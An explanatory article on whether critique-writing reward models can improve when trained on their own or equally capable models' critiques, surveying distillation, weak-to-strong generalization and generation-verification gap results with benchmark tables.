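# Can reward models trained on self-generated critiques improve without a stronger teacher model?

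## What is a critique-based reward model, and what does a teacher supply?

A reward model scores a language model's answers so that developers can train the language model to give higher-scoring ones. OpenAI and Anthropic used this kind of training for ChatGPT and Claude. A critique-based reward model writes an assessment of each answer, called a critique, before scoring it. Off-the-shelf language models often write poor critiques, so developers usually have a stronger model, the teacher, write critiques for the reward model to imitate. The developer of the strongest model has no such teacher. Can a reward model still improve if it is trained on its own critiques, or on those of a model no better than the one it scores?

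### Learning a score from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes two or more answers to a prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Because people cannot grade every answer the policy writes during training, developers train a reward model to predict their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that the reward model scores its answers higher. The reward model usually begins as a copy of the language model, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RewardBench*. Developers replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

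Nobody can tell the reward model what the right number is, because the data record only which answer won. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, closes the gap. It turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers into a probability that people prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the probability that people prefer A comes to 1/1.45, or about 0.69. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer people actually chose:

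loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the annotator chose A, the loss is about 0.37. If the annotator chose B, the loss is about 1.17 because the model had given that outcome a probability of only 0.31, and the update is larger and raises B's score relative to A's. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the probabilities or the loss, so a reward of 1.2 means little by itself.

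The labels are also noisy. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on older test sets of human preferences tops out between 60 and 70% because the annotators disagree with each other.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. They can train the policy on the reward model's scores, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Or they can leave the policy unchanged, have it write N answers to each prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N sampling.

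### Scalar models, judges and hybrids

The reward model described so far is a scalar one, which takes in text and outputs a number without an explanation. A judge is a language model that reads the prompt and one or more answers, often with a grading rubric, and writes out its reasoning followed by a verdict, such as "Answer 1 is better" or a mark out of ten. Any capable chat model can serve as a judge without further training. A hybrid writes a critique as a judge would, then computes a scalar score from the prompt, the answer and the critique. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, makes the same distinctions and calls the three types scalar, generative and semi-scalar.

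Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, built an early hybrid, CLoud. It keeps the language model's original output layer to write the critique and adds a second one to produce the score. Critic-RM, a hybrid that filters its own critiques against human labels, has the same structure. The distinction between hybrids and judges is not always clear. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a model to check a solution in writing and then answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". They used the probability of "Yes" as the score, which turns the verdict into a continuous number.

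A critique should help for two reasons. First, a scalar model has to do all its reasoning in one forward pass (a single run through the network), while a model that writes a critique first gets another pass for every word and can build on the words it has already written. Second, the language model learned during pretraining to work through calculations in writing, explain things and point out faults in text, but converting it to a scalar model removes the layer that puts these abilities to use.

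Zhang and colleagues give an example from grade-school mathematics. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, plus two other services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle. The solution under review charges him $8 for the bundle instead of $16, because it treats $10 as the price of both services together. A scalar model gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999. The critique-writing verifier calculated the correct $16, found the mistake and gave an average score of 0.0015 over 32 critiques. The verifier did less well on a harder problem from outside both models' training data. The scalar model gave a faulty solution 0.827, and the verifier's average was still 0.438, so some of its critiques must have missed the error.

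The gains across whole test sets are smaller than the cable example suggests. Ankner and colleagues trained scalar and CLoud models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from the same base models. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, writing critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 and 5.84 percentage points. When the models were used to pick the best of 16 answers, writing critiques raised the win rate of the picked answers by 1.84 and 0.89 points. Averaging over several critiques helped on reasoning tasks, by at most 0.70 points.

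### What the teacher hands over

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In reward modelling, a teacher can supply three things, and published methods combine them in various ways.

A teacher can supply critiques. In *Generative Verifiers*, the teacher, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote checks that a smaller model, Gemma2-9B, learned to imitate. Zhang and colleagues showed the teacher a solution with the correct final answer and discarded every check that reached the wrong verdict. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) uses a simpler design, in which the reward model receives other models' critiques as part of its input and never learns to write them.

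A teacher can supply preference labels or scores in place of human annotators. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models grade each answer against a rubric, and a smaller reward model learns to reproduce the median grade. The smaller model's written reasoning gets no supervision.

And it can supply example answers for the policy to copy, or for the reward model to compare.

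CLoud combines the first two. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct picked the winner of each pair and wrote the critiques, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers. Once the model had learned to write critiques from the teacher's examples, Ankner and colleagues replaced those examples with the model's own critiques and trained the scoring layer on them. When they kept the teacher's critiques instead, the best-of-16 win rate was 3.31 points lower for the small model and 1.56 points lower for the large one, presumably because the critiques used to train the scoring layer then differed from the ones it had to score in use. So CLoud does train on self-generated critiques, but it learned to write them from a teacher fifty times the size of the smaller model.

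A method can therefore drop the teacher in one role and keep it in another. A reward model that learns from its own critiques still has a teacher if GPT-4 labelled the pairs it trains on. People can also act as the critic. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, trains its critiques on human annotations, and *EnGRICH* (2026) relies on critiques from humans. This removes the stronger model but requires a lot of human writing.

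### The bootstrapping problem

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* that distilled critiques cannot improve a frontier model that has no stronger teacher. Meta ran into a similar limit with its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B and 70B models became significantly better at programming when they trained on data from a larger model, but training the largest model, 405B, on its own output did not help and could even make it worse.

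The 405B model began to improve when its developers ran the code it wrote. They put its solutions through syntax checkers and unit tests, sent the error messages back to the model for another attempt, and trained only on dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but right after correction. The developers were training a policy rather than a critic, but the difficulty is the same, and the remedy was an external signal, meaning information that did not come from the model's own judgement.

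A critic that is a copy of the policy, or only equally capable, may also miss the same mistakes the policy makes. If a policy overlooks the word "each" in the cable problem, a critic with the same weights may well overlook it too. The critic will then approve the arithmetic, and training on its critique will reinforce the error. The main reason to hope that a model can improve from its own critiques is that checking an answer may be easier than producing one, but this generation-verification gap may not exist for every kind of mistake.

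Selecting data by the model's own judgement can also hurt performance. For another part of the Llama 3 code data, earlier versions of Llama 3 graded answers for correctness and style, and the developers kept only those with full marks. Benchmark results fell at first because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. The developers had to revise answers to the hardest prompts until they got full marks.

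### Four claims in one phrase

"Improves without a stronger teacher" can mean at least four things:

1. The critique-based model is more accurate than a reward model without critiques that learned from the same preference labels.
2. It is more accurate than the same language model acting as a judge without any training.
3. It goes on improving when developers repeat the procedure, so that each round starts from a better critic than the last.
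4. Training a policy on its scores produces a better policy.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Beating the untrained judge is a low bar, since prompted judges tend to score below trained reward models. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, prompted as a judge, gets 77.8% of RewardBench right, against 97.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a scalar reward model. A method could raise that judge's score by ten points and still leave it well behind the scalar model, which writes no critiques. Comparing the method with a scalar model trained on the same labels is more informative, because it isolates what the critiques add. But the method still needs those labels, and if a stronger model wrote them, it still depends on a stronger teacher.

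Neither comparison shows whether the gains continue. A single round of training may only bring out an ability the model already had, leaving nothing for the next round to build on. The last two claims matter most to a frontier developer, but they also take more resources to test, so most of the published evidence is benchmark accuracy.

### RewardBench and its successors

The benchmark is usually RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer that people have verified. The prompts are divided into four sections: ordinary chat (358), chat with trick questions and wrong answers that look good (456), safety (740), and reasoning, meaning mathematics and code (1,431). A reward model is correct on a prompt if it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Its overall score is the percentage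 of prompts it gets correct, averaged over the sections, and guessing yields 50%.

The best open model in the original RewardBench paper scored 89.0, on an average that also counted some older test sets at half weight. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes performance on the benchmark as close to saturation, and adds that its design favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. That complicates comparisons here, because it gives an advantage to models that had a teacher. Researchers still report RewardBench, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, uses it alongside newer tests.

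The most direct successor is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same team. The reward model must pick the one correct answer among four, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. The prompts cover six domains, including factual accuracy, precise instructions ("Answer without the letter u") and questions with several equally good answers. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The scores below, from *CLM-as-a-Judge*, show roughly how much room for improvement each test leaves.

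| Benchmark | What it tests | Guessing | Qwen3-8B as judge | Qwen3-32B as judge | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Better of two answers, general | 50.0% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 97.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | Best of four answers, mostly new prompts | 25.0% | 67.5% | 73.2% | 87.6% |
| RM-Bench | Subtle errors, resistance to style | 50.0% | 67.6% | 72.6% | 92.3% |
| JudgeBench | Factual and logical correctness on hard problems | 50.0% | 61.1% | 61.5% | 76.4% |

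JudgeBench is the hardest of the four, and quadrupling the judge's size hardly improves its score. Specialised tests also exist. *OSReward* (2026), for example, tests how well 27 models judge whether an AI system completed a task on a computer.

Higher accuracy on such tests does not guarantee a better policy after RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation, among top models, between RewardBench scores and results after RLHF. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and downstream performance. But when they trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models, the benchmark was useful for little more than ruling out the worst ones. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

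The choice of base model did matter. Training often failed to improve the policy when the reward model came from a different base model, even if the reward model was top-ranked. A critic built from the policy itself automatically has the same base model, an advantage that leaderboard rankings don't measure. But Malik and colleagues trained scalar reward models, so it is unclear whether the advantage carries over to models that write critiques.

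## Why does the teacher's strength limit a distilled reward model?

A distilled reward model, the student, learns whatever its teacher does consistently. With enough examples, it can average out the teacher's random mistakes, but it can't tell from those examples that a mistake the teacher makes every time is a mistake. How much a weak teacher limits the student therefore depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes and on whether the student has another source of information, such as human labels or its own pretraining.

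### Changing only the critique writer

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, an early test by Ye and colleagues at Cohere and Oxford, kept the human labels fixed and varied the critic. The training data were 5,000 conversations in which a human annotator had marked the better of two answers. Six language models, from LLaMA2-7B-Chat to GPT-4 Turbo, each wrote a short critique of every answer. The reward models took critiques as input but did not write their own, so they still depended on the same critic to critique the test answers.

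Ye and colleagues repeated this with three starting checkpoints. LLaMA2-7B-Base and Command-35B-Base are base models. Command R is the chat model Cohere trained from Command-35B-Base. The table gives accuracy on the reasoning section of RewardBench.

| Critiques written by | Starting from LLaMA2-7B-Base | Starting from Command-35B-Base | Starting from Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54.5% | 71.8% | 90.3% |
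| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 43.1% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Command R | 58.8% | 78.7% | 87.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 66.8% | 71.9% | 84.3% |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 66.5% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Command R+ | 69.9% | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% | 85.3% | 87.1% |

LLaMA2-7B-Chat's critiques raised Command-35B-Base's accuracy by about two points, while GPT-4 Turbo's raised it by more than 13, with the same human labels in both cases. On the smaller base model, LLaMA2-7B-Chat's critiques lowered accuracy. They also contained more errors than Command R+'s critiques, scoring 0.63 against 0.77 on precision, which measures how much of a critique is factually correct.

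The last column is the most relevant to a developer without a stronger teacher. When Command R wrote the critiques for a reward model built from Command R, reasoning accuracy fell from 90.3 to 87.9% and safety accuracy from 75.1 to 65.3%. These critiques were unfiltered, whereas later methods keep only those whose verdict matches a human label. But with the same starting checkpoint, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered reasoning accuracy slightly more, so a weak critic can't be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues suspect that Command R had already trained on so much preference data that critiques had little to add. Command R's critiques did improve a reward model built from Command-35B-Base, by about seven points.

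Individual scores in the table deserve little weight. With only 5,000 training pairs, nearly all of these reward models scored below 50% on RewardBench's ordinary chat section, which is worse than guessing.

Ye and colleagues also estimated how many human-labeled pairs critiques can replace. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques beat one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques, so they claim that one pair with strong critiques is worth about 40 without. Critiques from weaker teachers replaced fewer pairs. With critiques from Command R+, 5,000 pairs matched about 90,000 without critiques (18 to one), and with critiques from Command R, they matched about 62,000 (12 to one). The gain also shrinks as human labels accumulate. Command R+'s critiques helped most between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs, and by 200,000 the reward models with and without them were about equally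 accurate.

### Why more data removes some errors and keeps others

Suppose a teacher picks the better answer in 80% of pairs and a student learns only from the teacher's labels. Assume that every pair has a right answer and that the test pairs resemble the training pairs. Assume also that the student starts with no prior knowledge, has unlimited data, and can fit any pattern in the labels.

If the errors are independent noise, the labels favour the better answer 80% of the time for every type of pair. The Bradley-Terry loss then pushes the score difference towards ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of the better answer. Any positive difference ranks the pair correctly, so the student's accuracy approaches 100% even though a fifth of its labels are wrong. It doesn't need much data of each type to get close. A majority vote over three labels is right 89.6% of the time, over five 94.2%,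 and over eleven 98.8%.

Now suppose that 15 of the 20 points of error are systematic. In 15% of pairs, one answer is polished but contains a factual error and the other is plain but correct, and the teacher always picks the polished one. The other five points of error are random and fall on the remaining 85% of pairs. The student averages out the random errors but copies the systematic ones, so its accuracy stops at 85%, five points above the teacher's. More data will only strengthen its preference for the polished answers.

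The student can even end up less accurate than its teacher. Suppose 25% of the pairs include a polished but wrong answer, and the teacher prefers that answer in 60% of them. Those mistakes still account for 15 points of error, and the teacher is still 80% accurate. But because most of the labels on these pairs favor the polished answer, the student learns to prefer it every time. It gets all of these pairs wrong and the rest right, so its accuracy is 75%.

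Human labels can have the same problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when shared conditions push annotators' judgements in one direction, the reward model will probably learn the shift. In its example, a preference probability moves from 0.50 to 0.53. Under Bradley-Terry, this turns a tie into a small, steady reward of about 0.12 for whatever feature the annotators favoured, and training a policy on that reward can magnify the effect.

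Experiments support the distinction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomized a growing share of a reward model's training labels. The model scored 80.4% on RewardBench when a quarter of the labels were random, 75.7% when half were, and 72.2% when three quarters were. Its accuracy fell to about chance (53.2%) only when every label was random.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), an OpenAI study, compared systematic and random teacher errors at equal label accuracy. The teachers and students were linear classifiers trained on the features that a language model computes for science questions. The teachers used only some of the features and the students used all of them, so a student could reproduce any mistake its teacher made. These students ended up hardly more accurate than their teachers. When the study instead trained students on correct labels, with enough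 flipped at random to match the teachers' accuracy, the students became much more accurate than the labels they learned from.

### What real teachers pass on

Real teachers make systematic errors, one of which is preferring their own writing. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B as a judge twice, once on verdicts and critiques from GPT-4 and once on those from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The judge taught by GPT-4 was more accurate on standard tests. For example, its accuracy on a sample of human preferences from Chatbot Arena was 58.5%, compared with 53.8% for the judge taught by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

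Liu and colleagues then tested both judges on pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer, because its prompt had led it off topic or asked for errors and omissions. The GPT-4-taught judge got 25.3% right and the GPT-3.5-taught judge 31.4%. With a second training set, the figures were 18.2% and 26.9%, respectively. Both judges did far worse than guessing, so most of the failure did not come from the choice of teacher, although the stronger teacher made it worse.

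The judge also learns the teacher's bias from the critiques. In another run, Liu and colleagues kept only the training pairs where the two teachers agreed on the verdict, so only the critiques differed. The GPT-4-taught judge still did worse on GPT-4's bad answers, scoring 24.7% against the other judge's 32.0% on one training set and 18.0% against 23.0% on the other. GPT-4's critiques tended to praise depth and citations, and the judge trained on them rewarded these qualities even in off-topic answers. Discarding critiques with wrong verdicts would not catch this bias, because a critique can reach the right verdict for skewed reasons.

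One remedy uses a smaller assistant model, either GPT-3.5 Turbo or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to screen GPT-4's labels and rewrite its critiques. This reduced the bias and kept accuracy on the standard tests high. A weaker model can help because it doesn't share GPT-4's bias toward GPT-4's own answers.

Telling the teacher what to value may not be enough to give the reward model those values. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model labelled preferences using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to those labels still rewarded it.

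*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a teacher can give high probability to plausible but wrong solutions, and low probability to correct ones that take an unfamiliar route. Its method uses a verifier to check results and determine when the student should follow the teacher. Students trained this way did better on reasoning and coding than students that always followed the teacher.

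### Does a better teacher always help?

The most systematic measurements of how a student depends on its teacher come from language-model pretraining. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students to match a teacher's probabilities for the next word, using models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that come next in real text. The teacher's size and the amount of data it had trained on affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy. Two teachers that predict text equally well should therefore be equally useful, even if they differ in size or amount of training data.

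Better teachers made better students only up to a point. After that, the student could no longer imitate the teacher well, and improving the teacher further made the student worse. This is known as the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) put the best teacher at about two and a half times the student's size, whereas Busbridge and colleagues attribute the gap to how well each model can learn, with size as one factor.

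They also found that distillation cannot beat ordinary training on real text if both have enough data or computing power. Distillation gets a student to a given level with less of either, provided that a teacher already exists. Similarly, Ye and colleagues' critiques helped most when human labels were scarce. The comparison is loose because predicting text is a different task from ranking answers, but it suggests that a frontier developer without a teacher can still make progress, though less efficiently, if it has enough other data.

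### Students that beat their teachers

In the worked example the student brought no knowledge of its own. A pretrained language model brings a great deal, and some of the students in *Distillation Scaling Laws* did outperform their teachers. Burns and colleagues studied this effect, which they call weak-to-strong generalization, in models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. To measure success they compared the student with the same large model trained on correct labels:

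performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%.

Students almost always outperformed their teachers, and on 22 language-understanding datasets the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised the median recovery from about 25% to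 nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and strongest student.

Recovery depends on the teacher's mistakes being hard to copy. When every question included a sentence revealing the teacher's verdict, recovery dropped from about 20% to almost zero, and the extra loss term barely helped.

Students did worst on reward modelling. On the preference data behind ChatGPT, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of increasingly large models, each labelling data for the next. This helped on chess puzzles but not on reward modelling, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to build a strong reward model through a series of small steps.

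*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models built from open models, with teachers of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. It used six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. With plain training on the teacher's labels, the student beat its teacher on the dataset used for training in nine of twelve cases, by up to 4.9 points. In the other three, it scored below the teacher, once by 3.1 points.

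The students fell an average of 1.0 point short of the strongly supervised ceiling on their own dataset and 6.4 points short on datasets they had not trained on. Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points to the weak labels, because most of the shortfall remained when the student trained on correct labels. A reward model trained on one set of preferences transfers poorly to another, even when its labels are correct.

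SEAM, one of the methods they compared, comes closer to critique-based training. The strong model writes reasons for and against the answers, based on stated principles, and the weak model then chooses the label. In one setting, the resulting student scored 15.7 points below its teacher on its own dataset, but 10.0 and 6.3 points above it on two others. Le and colleagues got steadier results by penalising the student for moving its internal representations too far from those of the pretrained model, which fits the idea that much of the student's knowledge comes from pretraining.

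Theoretical work is consistent with this. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses reward learning in small neural networks and treats weak-to-strong generalization as eliciting knowledge the strong model already has. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds in which the teacher's accuracy and calibration limit the student's, and warns against training too long on weak labels. Several weak teachers may do better than one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learned how to weight several weak models and typically gave the most weight to the best one, which had not been identified in advance.

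A frontier developer is in the weak-to-strong position, since any other model it might use as a teacher is weaker than its own. These results suggest that a weaker teacher's labels can still be useful. But they measure how much of its existing ability the strong model shows after training, so they don't show that it gained a new ability.

The other way for a reward model to surpass its teacher is to learn from human labels. Ye and colleagues prompted Command R+ to score answers directly from 0 to 10. Even when it wrote a critique first, it got only 36.9% on reasoning and 36.4% on Chat Hard, the section with trick questions. A reward model built on Command-35B-Base that read Command R+'s critiques got 81.4% on reasoning and 71.5% on Chat Hard, after training on 5,000 human labels that the prompted judge had not learned from.

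The margin overstates the reward model's advantage, because the judge often gave both answers the same score, especially on reasoning, and ties counted as mistakes. The judge did better on ordinary chat, at 56.7% against 30.7%. Still, a critic that judges poorly can evidently write critiques that help a reward model, if people supply the verdicts.

### Judges outside their teacher's data

The worked example also assumed that the test pairs resemble the training pairs. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when they don't, using four open judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Most of the judges had been trained on verdicts from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. JudgeLM, one of the four, scored 82.4% on its own test set, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. On MT-Bench, which has multi-turn conversations, the four judges scored between 48.7%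 and 55.2%, while GPT-4 scored 66.9%.

The judges did worst on LLMBar, a test with four adversarial sets in which the wrong answer is more fluent or more detailed than the right one. All sixteen scores fell between 16.5 and 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored between 64.2 and 76.6% on the same sets, so the judges had not simply inherited their teacher's mistakes. They had probably learned surface features that predicted the right verdict in their training data but the wrong one on LLMBar.

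Other results in the study support this reading. A DeBERTa classifier, which outputs only a verdict, scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set after training on the same data, almost as high as JudgeLM. The judges had also lost some of their ability to follow instructions. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and another judge, PandaLM, to explain their reasoning before the verdict, both kept to their usual format and wrote no explanation. Prometheus, a judge trained to grade one answer at a time, scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's test set when choosing between two answers and 54.2% when grading each answer separately.

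*JudgeLM* (2023) describes its own model more favourably. It reports that the model also worked on toxic conversations and on answers about images, where its precision was 2.5% higher than GPT-4's even when GPT-4 was given seven worked examples.

Newer small models are also better judges to begin with. In *SLMJury* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 agreed with the reference verdicts almost 90% of the time across eight benchmarks, without any fine-tuning as a judge. The best small models scored 92 to 97% on mathematics but only 76 to 80% on the commonsense reasoning test HellaSwag, so uneven performance across subjects is not limited to distilled judges.

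A fine-tuned reward model may also struggle to keep up with an improving policy. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges fine-tuned on answers from current models had trouble with answers from later ones, and all did worse on questions not seen in training. A policy's answers change throughout reinforcement learning, so even a judge that matches its teacher at the start may need new labels before training ends.

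## How can a critic no stronger than the policy supply a useful signal?

Suppose a policy writes answers, a copy of it judges them, and the developer trains the policy on the verdicts. No human label, test result or other model enters this closed loop, so it is hard to see how the policy could learn anything. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, trace this objection to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let H stand for what people want, M for the model, and Y for everything the model writes, including its verdicts. If H can affect Y only through M, then

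I(H; Y) ≤ I(H; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The model's critiques can't reveal more about what people want than the model itself does, and neither can a new model trained on them.

Suppose a company's customers want short answers, but nothing in the training data indicates this, and the model favours short and long answers equally often. Training on its own verdicts may give it a firm preference, but that preference is as likely to be wrong as right. More verdicts from the same model won't change those odds, though a few dozen labels from customers probably would.

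### Knowledge that the first answer does not use

The inequality limits the information a model contains, but the model's first answer may use only part of that information. For example, a model may get it wrong if it answers immediately when asked whether 391 is prime. If it tries one divisor after another in writing, it will find that 17 × 23 = 391. The model could already multiply, so the correction took extra computation but no new information. After training on many corrected answers, the model may get such questions right without the written steps.

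Huang and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, and treat self-improvement as a way to make it easier to reach. A judge can help because it sees the finished answer. If the task is to factor 391, the judge only has to check that 17 × 23 is 391, while the policy had to find the factors. The judge can also reason about a doubtful step at greater length than the policy did, or pick out one good answer among many poor ones.

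Self-critique can't supply facts that the model never learned and can't infer from what it knows. A model trained before an election can't deduce the winner by thinking longer. Many preferences can't be inferred either, because they depend on who the users are and what they want. If the model learned in training that readers dislike padding, a judge can apply that preference more consistently than the policy does, but it can't discover that a particular company's customers are an exception. Training without outside feedback is better suited to mathematics, because the validity of a proof follows from rules the model may already have learned.

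### How a mediocre judge can improve a policy

Suppose a policy answers 60% of questions correctly. Its judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 48 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right. If the policy learns to produce answers like the accepted ones, its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%.

The calculation is simpler in odds:

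odds after selection = odds before selection × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

The policy's odds of answering correctly start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The judge is twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so the odds among accepted answers double to 3, meaning 75% are right. If it were equally likely to accept either, the odds would stay at 1.5 and selection would not improve accuracy.

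A judge can help even when its verdicts are less accurate than the policy's answers. If the policy is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, the judge's verdicts are correct only 55% of the time, but about 65% of the answers it accepts are right. A judge that accepts everything gives the correct verdict 60% of the time, but the answers it accepts are no more accurate than before.

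The first round removed many of the errors the judge could detect, so those left for the second round are mostly ones the judge tends to miss. The table shows how much this affects the second round.

| Case | Right before selection | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 60% | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Round two, remaining errors no harder to detect | 75% | 80% | 40% | 86% |
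| Round two, remaining errors harder to detect | 75% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Round two, judge can't tell them from right answers | 75% | 80% | 80% | 75% |

The 86% would hold only if the judge's mistakes were random, so that an error it missed once had the same chance of being caught the next time. Consistent mistakes set the limit, as they do with a teacher's labels.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity that researchers can measure before any training. Let f be the policy and J(f) the average quality of its answers, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A judge g gives each answer y to a prompt x a score, û(x, y), and a function w converts the score into a weight. In the simplest case, answers above a threshold get a weight of 1 and the others get 0. The reweighted policy f* produces each answer with probability

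f*(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(û(x, y))

and the generation-verification gap is the improvement that results:

gap(f, g) = J(f*) − J(f)

For self-improvement, f and g are the same model. In round one of the example, the gap is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15.

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which is the improvement on each prompt divided by the room left for improvement, averaged over prompts. This makes strong and weak policies easier to compare, because a policy that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. If every prompt behaved like the example, the relative gap would be 0.15/0.40, or 0.375.

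The definition reweights answers to the same prompt. This matters because a filter applied across prompts can raise average accuracy just by discarding the hard ones, as happened with the Llama 3 code data. Measuring the gap before training also excludes some side effects of training. Two of the models Song and colleagues trained improved in accuracy by more than their gap, because training taught them to put the answer in the required format.

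### What Song and colleagues found

The study used base models from seven families, including Qwen, Llama and Yi. For each prompt, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each once. Song and colleagues tried three kinds of judgement. The first was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In the second, the model wrote out its reasoning and then a verdict or a score from 1 to 10, much as a critic does. The third was a knockout tournament between answers.

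On two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly all of these methods, even though they solved a fair number of problems. Medium and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned before judging, but some medium models had none when they only labelled answers as correct or incorrect. When models wrote out their reasoning and gave a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. The growth in the relative gap is encouraging for a frontier developer, whose model has had the most pretraining, although it was measured on models released by 2024 and on tasks with definite answers.

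Song and colleagues then had different models judge each other's outputs. The gap grew with the judge's strength and shrank with the policy's, presumably because a stronger policy's mistakes were harder to find. A weaker model judging a stronger one sometimes produced no gain. A critic that is a copy of the policy at least gets stronger as the policy does.

The gap also depended heavily on the task. Song and colleagues tested models on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The figures below are for Qwen-2 models.

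| Model size | Accuracy on factual questions | Gap | Accuracy on Sudoku | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

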